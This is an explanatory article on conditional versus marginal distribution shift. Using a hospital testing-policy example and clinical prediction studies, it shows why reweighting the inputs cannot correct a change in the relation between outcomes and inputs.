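# Conditional and marginal distribution shift: when a change in selection cannot be corrected by reweighting the inputs

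## What changes when a data distribution shifts?

A predictive model uses facts about a case to guess an outcome, such as whether an email is spam or whether a patient has a disease. People build and check such models on past cases, and the standard methods of machine learning assume that future cases will come from the same probability distribution, but often they do not. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is any difference between the distribution that a model's training or evaluation data came from and the distribution of the cases on which people later use the model.

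A hospital's data may shift because it begins to admit older patients, or because its doctors change who gets a blood test even though the patients stay the same. If a diagnostic model takes test orders as an input, both changes alter its data, but they affect different parts of the distribution, so a correction that works for one may fail for the other.

### A model, a loss and a small hospital

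Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f for the model. The model is fixed: nobody retrains it, and the only question is how well it will do. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against the truth. The simplest one gives 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss under a distribution P is

E_P[ℓ(Y, f(X))],

the average loss over all the cases that P could produce. An evaluator estimates it by averaging the loss over a sample of cases with known outcomes. With the 0/1 loss it is just the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. Let P be the distribution in training or evaluation and Q the distribution in use. A distribution shift means that Q differs from P, and what matters in practice is how far the expected loss under Q lies from the expected loss under P.

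The hospital comes from a simulation by Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. Half of the patients are sick (Y = 1) and half are healthy (Y = 0). Doctors order a laboratory test (O = 1) for 73.1% of the sick and 26.9% of the healthy, so half of all patients get one. For 10,000 patients the counts are:

| | Tested | Not tested | Total |
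|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 3,655 | 1,345 | 5,000 |
| Healthy | 1,345 | 3,655 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

In the simulation, every tested patient also has a test result, which a sensible model would use, but a cruder rule is enough to show the problem. The rule predicts "sick" exactly when a doctor has ordered a test. It is right about the 3,655 sick patients with a test and the 3,655 healthy patients without one, for an accuracy of 73.1%. It uses no medical knowledge and works only because doctors tend to test people who are ill. Thams and colleagues observe that the order is therefore evidence of disease, whatever the result.

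### One distribution, several factorisations

The table is a joint distribution of O and Y, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting it into factors:

P(O,Y) = P(Y) P(O|Y) = P(O) P(Y|O).

The product P(Y) P(O|Y) combines the share of patients who are sick with the rates at which doctors test the sick and the healthy. The product P(O) P(Y|O) combines the share of patients who are tested with the rates of disease among the tested and the untested. Both products give the same four joint probabilities, so they describe the hospital today equally well. The choice between them matters once the distribution shifts, because we then have to say which factor changes and which stays the same.

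Suppose an epidemic raises the share of sick patients from 50% to 80%, while doctors go on testing the sick and the healthy at the old rates. This changes P(Y) but leaves P(O|Y) the same. Out of 10,000 patients, the doctors now test 5,848 sick people and 538 healthy ones, or about 64% of all patients. Suppose instead that the hospital takes in more patients who arrive with a test order, until 64% have one, but the share of sick patients stays the same within both the tested and untested groups. In this case P(O) changes while P(Y|O) stays fixed, and only 56% of the patients are sick. Knowing only that testing rose to 64% is therefore not enough to tell which shift occurred.

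The crude rule keeps its accuracy of 73.1% in both histories because the numbers happen to be symmetrical (the rule is right equally often in every row and every column of the table). Still, this shows that a shift need not do any harm. A different kind of change would leave the share of sick patients at one half but alter P(O|Y). That would be a change in testing policy, the rule or habit by which doctors order tests, and the crude rule depends entirely on that policy.

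Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give a definition general enough to cover all of these. They sort the variables in X and Y into three groups. Z holds the variables whose distribution stays fixed. W holds the variables whose distribution may change for given values of Z. V holds whatever remains. The joint distribution then factorises as

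P(X,Y) = P(V|W,Z) P(W|Z) P(Z),

and a shift replaces P(W|Z) with some new Q(W|Z) while the other two factors stay as they were. If Z is empty, the distribution of W moves on its own and the shift is marginal. If Z is not empty, the shift is conditional. The variables in V may still look different afterwards. When doctors order more tests, the records contain more results. What stays constant is how V depends on W and Z.

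Each familiar kind of shift corresponds to a choice of the three groups Z, W and V. In covariate shift, Z is empty and W = X, so P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not (covariates are the inputs). In label shift, Z is empty and W = Y, so P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, as in the epidemic. A Y|X shift is any change in P(Y|X), the distribution of the outcome given the model's inputs. In its pure form, Z = X and W = Y, so the same kinds of patients arrive but different proportions of them are sick. A fuller version of the hospital example includes age A and test result L among the inputs. When its testing policy changes, Z = (A,Y), W is the test order O, and V = L. Doctors change how they order tests for patients of a given age and disease status, while the distribution of age and disease and the behaviour of the test stay the same.

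Choosing Z requires some knowledge of the hospital. Suppose that doctors test older patients more often, and that an evaluator leaves age out of Z, lets P(O|Y) change and holds P(L,A|O,Y) fixed. More testing then makes the population older, because tested patients are older and there are now more of them. This shift is mathematically valid, but Thams and colleagues point out that a real change in laboratory testing should not change the distribution of age. Subbaswamy and colleagues say informally that a shift in P(W|Z) corresponds to a real change in how W comes about if Z contains enough variables to adjust for confounding, meaning common causes of W and of the variables in V that W affects.

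### Where the terms come from

Statisticians worked on the problem long before it had these names. Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper dealt with cases such as sample surveys and designed experiments, where the inputs are distributed differently in the sample than in the whole population. In the 2009 volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira called covariate shift only a special form of what statisticians knew as incomplete data or selection bias.

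Shimodaira's remedy was a version of importance weighting, which rests on the identity

E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] = E_P[w(X,Y) ℓ(Y, f(X))], where w(X,Y) = Q(X,Y)/P(X,Y).

Reweighting counts each case from the old distribution in proportion to how much more common, or rarer, it is under the new one. To estimate a model's loss in the epidemic from the old records, an evaluator would count every sick patient 1.6 times (0.8/0.5) and every healthy patient 0.4 times (0.2/0.5). Under covariate shift, the weight reduces to w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which depends only on the inputs. Most people in the field now use "reweighting" to mean this input-only form, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes as a widely adopted strategy. Weights that depend only on the inputs may not reproduce other kinds of shift.

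"Dataset shift" became a common heading through the 2009 volume, which grew out of a workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey lists six kinds of shift, organised by how the data arise: covariate shift, prior probability shift (an older name for label shift), sample selection bias, deliberately rebalanced data, changes in measurement, and changes in the mix of sources. His example of covariate shift is predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits.

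Even so, the names multiplied. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) lists "concept shift", "changes of classification", "fracture points" and "contrast mining in classification learning" as names that various studies had given to dataset shift as a whole, and rightly says that this confuses discussion. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues had proposed "dataset shift" as the name for every change, with covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift as types of it, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) recounts. Researchers only partly adopted these terms. Prior probability shift is also called "target shift" and "global drift", according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), and *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023)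 credits the now common "label shift" to Lipton and colleagues in 2018. Researchers on data streams often call any kind of change "concept drift". *SHIFT15M* (2021), a fashion dataset with several shifts built into it, uses the Z, W, V scheme under the name "general dataset shift". Usage has more or less converged for the overall term, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) treats "distribution shift" and "dataset shift" as synonyms.

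### Two ways to misread "conditional shift"

Much of the literature uses "conditional shift" more narrowly than Subbaswamy and colleagues do. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) reserves the term for cases in which P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) does not. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) still define it this way in *TAFFY*, where they generate artificial tables to train a model for tabular data. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) apply it to any change in P(X|Y), such as tumours that look different on different scanners, and call a change in P(Y|X) "concept shift". Even the "general conditional shift" in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) is a restricted change in P(X|Y), in which the ratio of the new density of X given Y to the old density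 must be the same function of x for every value of Y.

In the two-variable hospital, the narrow and general meanings coincide, since O is the only input and a new testing policy changes P(O|Y). They differ once age is also an input. A change in P(X|Y) can then involve the ages of the sick as well as their chances of being tested, so the narrow term cannot single out the doctors' behaviour as the general one can. From here on, the term has its general meaning, a change in P(W|Z) for whatever W and Z the situation calls for.

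Also, not every conditional shift is a Y|X shift. In an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, the inputs X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables, and Y equals 1 exactly when X1 is greater than sin(2·X2). Changing the distribution of X2 given X1 while keeping P(X1) fixed is a conditional shift, with X1 in Z and X2 in W. But P(Y|X) stays the same because the inputs still determine Y completely, by the same formula.

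The same holds whenever Z and W contain only inputs and V contains Y. The factor P(V|W,Z) is then the product of the distribution of any remaining inputs, given W and Z, and the distribution of Y given all the inputs, which is P(Y|X). The shift doesn't change P(V|W,Z), so it doesn't change P(Y|X) either. It changes only P(X), which makes it a covariate shift as well as a conditional one. For example, suppose doctors at a hospital ordered tests by age and ignored signs of illness. If they changed the age threshold, a patient of a given age, test status and result would be as likely to be sick as before.

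A marginal shift also doesn't guarantee a stable P(Y|X). Label shift is marginal by definition, yet in the epidemic the share of sick people among tested patients rises from 73.1% to 91.6% (5,848 out of 6,386), although the doctors have changed nothing. A few shifts fit two definitions. If doctors tested every sick patient and no healthy one, an epidemic would change P(Y) and P(O) but leave P(O|Y) and P(Y|O) the same, so it would count as both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by requiring P(X|Y) to change in covariate shift.

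Whether a shift changes P(Y|X) is a separate question from whether it is marginal or conditional. To answer it, we check which of the three groups contains Y. In the running example, doctors respond to illness, so Y belongs in Z, and the argument that P(Y|X) stays the same, which held when doctors went by age alone, no longer applies.

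## Why does a change in testing policy alter the link between inputs and outcomes?

A doctor orders a blood test before knowing whether the patient has the disease. The doctor relies on signs such as a grey face, confused speech or a relative's worried account. The order is in the record, but much of this evidence never enters the record in a form that a model can use. Writing the testing policy as P(O|A,Y), with orders depending directly on the disease, is shorthand for a chain in which disease produces signs and signs lead doctors to order tests.

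Suppose that one sign appears in 80% of the hospital's sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones, and that doctors order the test for 88.5% of patients with the sign and 11.5% of those without it. This gives the testing rates in the running example, 73.1% for the sick and 26.9% for the healthy. Among patients with the sign, 80% are sick whether or not anyone tests them. If the record included the sign, the test order would therefore add no information about whether a patient is sick, and a change in ordering habits would not change the risk for a given record. But nobody records the sign, so the model uses the order as a substitute, which works only while doctors keep responding to the sign in the same way.

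### The calculation for a tested patient

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a tested patient is sick:

P(Y=1|O=1) = P(O=1|Y=1) P(Y=1) / [P(O=1|Y=1) P(Y=1) + P(O=1|Y=0) P(Y=0)].

Under the old policy this is (0.731 × 0.5) / (0.731 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.5) = 0.731. Now suppose the hospital decides to test nearly everybody, and doctors order the test for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. The same formula gives (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5. For 10,000 patients the counts become:

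| | Tested | Not tested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Healthy | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The same 5,000 patients are sick as before, but the risk for a tested patient has fallen from 73.1% to 50%, and the risk for an untested patient has risen from 26.9% to 50%. The crude rule, which predicts "sick" whenever a test is ordered, is now right about 4,500 sick patients and 500 healthy ones. Its accuracy drops from 73.1% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

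The link changes because doctors no longer test sick patients at a higher rate than healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease among tested patients equal the odds before the order multiplied by the ratio P(O=1|Y=1)/P(O=1|Y=0), which was 2.72 under the old policy and is 1 under the new one. If doctors had instead halved their testing rates for both sick and healthy patients, the amount of testing would have fallen but the ratio would still be 2.72, and 73.1% of tested patients would still be sick. The risk for untested patients would rise from 26.9% to 42.3%, because many more sick people would go without a test.

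A real model would also use the test result. For simplicity, we ignore age and assume that the result depends only on whether the patient is sick. The result then has its own ratio, which multiplies the ratio for the order. A mildly reassuring result that is twice as common in healthy patients as in sick ones has a ratio of 0.5. Under the old policy, the odds of disease are 2.72 × 0.5 = 1.36, a risk of 58%. Under the new policy, they are 0.5, a risk of 33%. A model that learned the old probabilities would still predict a 58% risk, although a patient with the same record is now probably healthy.

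Deleting the test order from the inputs does not necessarily help. If a model is trained only on patients with results, 73.1% of whom were sick, its baseline estimate of risk reflects the old testing policy. A model trained on everyone needs a value for each untested patient's missing result. If the developer fills in the average result every time, that exact number marks a patient as untested.

### How much an order reveals

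The largest direct measurement of this effect comes from two Boston hospitals. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examines how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted survival among all 669,452 eligible patients the hospitals saw in one year between 2005 and 2006. Survival meant being alive three years after that year ended. The first analysis ignored the test results and used only whether a patient's record contained the test. After adjustment for age, sex and race, and correction for the number of tests examined, the presence of a test was statistically significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%).

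For 211 of those tests, the tested patients were more likely to die. Blood gas tests, which measure oxygen and carbon dioxide, had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, the tested patients were less likely to die. These included cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A test order can therefore indicate a higher or lower risk of death, depending on why doctors order that test.

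Agniel and colleagues then compared the results with the circumstances of the order (the hour, the day of the week, and the time since the previous test of the same kind) as predictors of survival. For 174 tests, the results, the circumstances or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of these (68%), the circumstances predicted survival better than the results did. The white blood cell count is their main example. Among patients tested at 4 am with a normal count, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, the survival rate was 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so having the test at that hour was a worse sign than an abnormal result in the afternoon.

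The models in the study were deliberately simple, and a model that also included diagnoses and medication might gain less from the timing. The hour can also carry biological information, because some laboratory values rise and fall over the day. Researchers can also mistake an effect of sampling for a biological one. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

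Other records show the same link between illness and measurement. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia services, grouping them by the scale anaesthetists use to rate general health. Severely ill patients, in class 4, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, in class 1. A smaller but still large gap appears in *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026), which covers 297,861 participants in All of Us, a US research programme. The blood protein albumin was missing for 32.1% of those who developed functional decline and for 51.4% of the rest. In a much smaller case study, *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), every patient had a blood pressure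 reading, but 57% had no value for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and 99% had none for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Staff take blood pressure routinely but order the other two tests only when they decide a patient needs them.

Developers often deliberately give models information about which values are missing. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), on predicting bloodstream infections, tries models with an extra input for each variable to mark whether its value is missing, because a missing value may be related to the patient's condition. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) warns that predictions based on missingness may be fragile when a hospital changes its procedures. Both points follow from the Bayes calculation, in which the test order is useful evidence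 under one policy and worthless under the other. However, none of the studies of missingness above observed a policy change and measured its effect on a model.

### Clinical presence shift

A more recent paper, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025), names this kind of change and comes closer to testing it. The paper uses "clinical presence" for the contact between patients and the health system that produces the record. This covers when encounters happen and what staff measure at each one. The term "clinical presence shift" had already appeared in the title of an earlier version, *DeepJoint* (2022).

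The definition separates the observable covariates X, which somebody could measure, from the observed covariates X\*, which the record contains. O now marks which covariates staff have measured, and E is the time since the last encounter. In a clinical presence shift, the joint distribution of O and E changes, while the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X, E and O stay the same. If measuring a patient has no effect on the outcome, the population is as ill as before.

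The unrecorded sign fits this definition. It belongs to X but not to X\*, its frequency and its relation to disease stay fixed, and only the doctors' response to it changes. In the recorded data, that change raises the share of patients with an order from 50% to 90%, which shifts the distribution of the model's inputs. It also lowers the share of sick people among the tested from 73.1% to 50%, which changes P(Y | inputs). Jeanselme and colleagues call this a combination of covariate shift and concept shift, using "concept shift" to mean a change in P(Y | inputs). Covariate shift strictly requires P(Y | inputs) to stay the same, so it is more exact to say that the input distribution and P(Y | inputs) change together.

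The paper also proposes DeepJoint, a model that predicts clinical presence as well as survival. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, takes in a patient's laboratory results, markers for missing tests, and the time since the last set of results. It condenses these into a summary that three further networks use to predict survival, when the next measurement will take place, and which tests staff will do then. Training on all three tasks is meant to make the summary depend less on one particular observation process. The theoretical support for this is a theorem about training on several tasks, which holds only for infinitesimally small changes in the input. The paper acknowledges that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small, and a jump to testing 90% of patients would be larger.

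For their experiment, Jeanselme and colleagues selected 31,692 adults and 21 laboratory tests from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions to one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The models used data from the first 24 hours after admission to predict survival from then on. The researchers could not compare years because the database's publishers had shuffled the dates to protect patients, but the day of the week was intact. Among patients who went on to do well, those admitted at a weekend had fewer kinds of test than those admitted on a weekday, which suggested a natural experiment.

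For each method, they trained one model on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on the same held-out weekend patients. They measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who dies sooner has the higher predicted risk. The "transfer loss" is the absolute difference in C-index between the two models, so a smaller figure means that training on weekday rather than weekend patients made less difference.

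| Method | Use of clinical presence | Transfer loss (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | Missing-test markers and elapsed time as inputs; also predicts later measurements | 0.011 (0.009) |
| Feature | Missing-test markers and elapsed time as inputs | 0.011 (0.009) |
| Last | None; uses the latest results | 0.015 (0.009) |
| Resample | None; averages results by the hour | 0.015 (0.011) |
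| Ignore | None; uses the sequence of results | 0.016 (0.012) |
| Count | Number of times staff did each test | 0.017 (0.010) |
| GRU-D | Missing-test markers, with a memory that fades over time | 0.020 (0.012) |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring clinical presence makes models transfer less well, contrary to the common view that leaving it out is safer. These figures only weakly support that conclusion. The best and worst methods differ by 0.009, about the size of the standard deviations, and the two methods with the largest losses both use clinical presence. DeepJoint does no better overall than Feature, which has the same inputs but none of the extra tasks. Its advantage appears mainly in predictions for 30 days ahead, where its loss is 0.013 and Feature's is 0.021. The benefit of including clinical presence is clearer within a single setting. When patients were split at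 random, without regard to the day, adding this information improved accuracy, with Count beating Last and Feature beating Ignore.

The weekend comparison also changes the patient population, since people admitted at weekends have worse outcomes on average and may be ill in different ways. Testing both models on the same patients makes their scores comparable, but they still learned from different populations. The transfer loss therefore includes the effects of both test ordering and any differences between those populations.

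### A sepsis model scored before doctors acted

A model that depends on doctors' suspicions should do badly on patients whose illness no doctor yet suspects. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on the Epic sepsis model, a commercial system that many US hospitals used for warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculated a new risk score every 20 minutes from the patient's electronic record. The data came from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020, so the results describe the system as it was then. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of those stays.

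Kamran and colleagues varied when they stopped counting the model's scores. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after a clinician's first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged only one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

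The last cut matters so much because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria. A conventional evaluation "before onset" therefore still includes many hours in which a doctor had already acted. Blood cultures made the largest difference of the four. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only the scores that followed a blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they excluded only those that followed an order for fluids. Doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so we would expect this result if the model's scores reflected that suspicion.

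Part of the drop comes from predicting earlier in the stay, when there is less information and the patient may not yet be very ill. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders among its inputs. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. Earlier prediction could therefore account for most of the Epic model's loss, and the remaining 0.06 is consistent with a reliance on orders. When Kamran and colleagues compared cases with similar amounts of data, the Epic model still did worse before the first order than before the sepsis criteria were met, although the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew.

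Ordering habits did not change in this study; only the scoring window did. The result is therefore about a model's dependence on the old policy and does not measure the damage from a new one. But such policies do change. Kamran and colleagues mention a US quality measure that rewards hospitals for treating sepsis early. If a hospital responded by measuring lactate in every new arrival, a lactate order would barely help the model identify who was in danger.

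### Covid-19 and the trouble with before-and-after comparisons

The rules on who could be tested for Covid-19 changed within months, so the pandemic might seem to offer a direct way to study this effect. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, trained models to diagnose Covid-19 from routine blood tests at a hospital in Linz, Austria. For each of the 100 most common measurements, the models received the value and a marker for whether it was missing. The data included about 71,000 cases from 2019, which were certain to be negative because the virus had not yet reached Austria, and about 9,000 cases from 2020 that had a PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus.

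Roland and colleagues scored the models in three ways. For a model based on decision trees, the AUROC was 0.963 on a random sample of all the patients. It fell to 0.917 when the test sample contained only people from 2020, all of whom had had a PCR test. They suggest that people with Covid-like symptoms have similar blood results whether or not they are infected, which would make suspected Covid-19 cases harder to classify than patients from 2019. This first drop reflects who gets tested, although the comparison also mixes two years.

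For the third evaluation, Roland and colleagues trained on data up to October 2020 and tested on data from November and December. The AUROC fell again, to 0.814. The share of positive cases in the test sample rose from about 8% to 32%, but that alone does not change an AUROC. A change in testing policy may have contributed to the drop, but the researchers also list the season, virus mutations and changes in PCR technology as possible causes of shifts in such data. Their study design cannot show how much each factor contributed.

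In the British study *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined how the way people come to be tested affects the data. They collected recordings of coughs, breathing and speech from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Many came from the national testing service, where most people had taken a test because they had symptoms, and others came from a separate monitoring programme. Infection and symptoms therefore both affected who ended up in the data. The correlation between infection and symptoms was 0.66 in the study, against 0.15 in an illustrative general population in which 2% of people were infected.

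The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.846 on a random split. When Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected participants on age, gender and reported symptoms, its AUROC fell to 0.619. Most of its apparent ability to detect Covid-19 from a voice had come from differences in those characteristics, above all symptoms, which people can report without a recording. If a country moved from testing people with symptoms to testing everyone, symptoms and infection would be less closely linked among the people tested, and a classifier like this would lose much of its accuracy even if the disease sounded the same. The matching shows how much the classifier relied on that link, but it is a re-analysis of data from one recruitment process.

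In studies that follow models over time, a drop in performance can have several possible explanations. *Prediction of SARS-CoV-2-positivity from million-scale complete blood counts using machine learning* reports that a model from Brazil's first wave of infections performed worse during the second. The suggested reasons include a different prevalence of Covid-19, the return of other diseases as restrictions eased, a new variant that may have affected the blood differently, and PCR tests that may have missed that variant. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) finds that, in US national Covid-19 data, models trained around June 2021 later lost the most accuracy. The mix of ages and states in the data was also changing around that time.

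Comparisons between hospitals also fail to isolate the effect of testing policy, because the hospitals' patients differ too. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that a model that depends heavily on one test could become unsafe at a hospital where that test is uncommon. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes research on more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the Epic model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital with many cancer patients may well order different tests for them, so a drop in accuracy there could come from the patients, the ordering or both.

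## When does reweighting the inputs reproduce a shift, and when does it fail?

Weights that depend only on the inputs cannot reproduce a change in P(Y|X). If a hospital's new testing policy changes P(Y|X), an evaluator therefore cannot calculate the policy's effect by reweighting the old records by their inputs. Such a calculation would be useful because hospitals rarely change their testing policy without changing something else too.

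The proof is short. Let w(x) be any non-negative weight that averages 1 under P. Reweighting replaces the old distribution with

Q_w(x,y) = w(x) P(x,y) = w(x) P(x) P(y|x).

Summing over y gives the new distribution of the inputs, Q_w(x) = w(x) P(x). Dividing Q_w(x,y) by Q_w(x) gives

Q_w(y|x) = P(y|x)

for every x that has a positive weight. In the running example, an evaluator can count each tested patient twice or ten times, and 73.1% of them will still be sick, because sick and healthy patients with the same record get the same weight.

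Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, prove a slightly stronger version. If the weight depends only on some summary of the inputs, such as the model's own prediction, then the distribution of Y given that summary also stays the same. They use this to create artificial "environments" from a single dataset, each a covariate shift of the original data. In their simulations, the resulting models also coped with changes to variables that Y affects, as disease affects test orders. Reweighting alone does not ensure this robustness, which also requires assumptions about how Y arises.

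Reweighting the inputs can reproduce a shift only if it is a covariate shift and every kind of input that occurs under Q also occurred under P. In that case, the weights w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) reproduce Q exactly.

### The exact criterion

A shift may involve variables that the model never receives, such as the unrecorded sign that prompts a doctor to order a test. Write U for these variables. The full weight is

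w(x,y,u) = Q(x,y,u) / P(x,y,u).

Since the loss depends only on the inputs and the outcome, the evaluator can average the full weight over everything else:

E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] = E_P[w̄(X,Y) ℓ(Y, f(X))], where w̄(x,y) = E_P[w(X,Y,U) | X=x, Y=y].

The hospital used to test 88.5% of patients with the sign and 11.5% of those without it, and now starts to test 90% of both groups. The full weight is therefore 1.02 for a tested patient with the sign and 7.83 for one without. Among tested patients, 97% of the sick had the sign but only 66% of the healthy did, so the average weight is 1.23 for the sick and 3.35 for the healthy. These averages are the ratios of the new testing rate to the old one, 0.9/0.731 for the sick and 0.9/0.269 for the healthy, so an evaluator can calculate them without any record of the sign.

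Now suppose the evaluator uses a weight v(x) that depends only on the inputs. The error in the estimated loss is

E_P[(v(X) − w̄(X,Y)) ℓ(Y, f(X))].

If w̄(x,y) is the same for every outcome y, the evaluator can set v(x) equal to it, and the error is zero for any loss. If w̄ differs between sick and healthy patients with the same record, v(x) can match it for one group at most, and a loss that counts only the other group will come out wrong. Input reweighting is therefore correct for every loss exactly when the average of w given x and y does not depend on y. ("Every loss" means any way of scoring cases by their inputs and outcome.)

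*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) proves an equivalent result, that P(Y|X) stays fixed if and only if the density ratio for the inputs alone equals the ratio for inputs and outcome together. Tasche also derives two formulas that link the ratios. The input weight is the average joint weight of patients with those inputs in the old data, which for tested patients is 0.731 × 1.23 + 0.269 × 3.35 = 1.8. The joint weight is the input weight multiplied by Q(y|x)/P(y|x), which for tested sick patients is 1.8 × 0.5/0.731 = 1.23.

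Input weights can give correct estimates even when the criterion fails. They are always correct for anything that depends on the inputs alone, such as how many patients a model will flag. They can also be right by luck. In the epidemic that raises the share of sick patients to 80%, they correctly estimate that the crude rule's accuracy will stay at 73.1%, even though they put the share of sick patients at 56%.

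### No change in testing policy passes

A change in testing policy leaves the shares of sick and healthy patients as they were. Suppose that such a change did meet the criterion, with a weight a for every tested patient and b for every untested one. Then the weights would have to average 1 among the sick and 1 among the healthy:

0.731a + 0.269b = 1

0.269a + 0.731b = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.462(a − b) = 0, so a and b are equal. Both equal 1, meaning the testing policy has not changed. With prevalence fixed and these starting rates, any change in testing policy fails the criterion.

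The same argument works for any pair of old testing rates, as long as they differ between the sick and the healthy. It also works if the model receives the test result, because the test's behavior does not change and so cancels out of the weight. If age is an input, the two equations apply within each age group. The argument fails only if doctors test sick and healthy patients of the same age at the same rate.

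For the hospital that now tests 90% of everyone, the input weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for tested patients and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the rest. Here is what they do to the old records, next to the joint weights:

| | Old count | Input weight | Reweighted count | Joint weight | Reweighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, sick | 3,655 | 1.8 | 6,579 | 1.23 | 4,500 |
| Tested, healthy | 1,345 | 1.8 | 2,421 | 3.35 | 4,500 |
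| Untested, sick | 1,345 | 0.2 | 269 | 0.37 | 500 |
| Untested, healthy | 3,655 | 0.2 | 731 | 0.14 | 500 |

The crude rule is right about tested sick patients and untested healthy ones. With input weights, these groups total 6,579 + 731 = 7,310 out of 10,000, so the predicted accuracy is still 73.1%. With joint weights, they total 4,500 + 500 = 5,000, which gives the true accuracy of 50%.

Input weights also imply that 6,848 patients are sick, a rise in prevalence from 50% to 68.5%. An evaluator who knows that the patients have not changed could spot the mistake from this number, but one who sees only the model's inputs could not. The standard way to estimate prevalence under covariate shift is to average the old risks over the new inputs (Tasche, 2022, *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*). Here that gives 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9%, which is again 68.5%.

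The predicted accuracy would be 73.1% at any testing rate, since the rule used to be right for 73.1% of tested patients and 73.1% of untested ones. Suppose the hospital now tests every second patient to arrive. Half of all patients still get a test, so both input weights are exactly 1 and the evaluator sees no shift, but the rule's accuracy has fallen to 50%.

Joint weights avoid these errors, but the evaluator must also know the outcomes in the old records and the new testing rates for the sick and the healthy. An announcement that the hospital will test 90% of each group gives both new rates, but a report that the overall rate has reached 90% doesn't.

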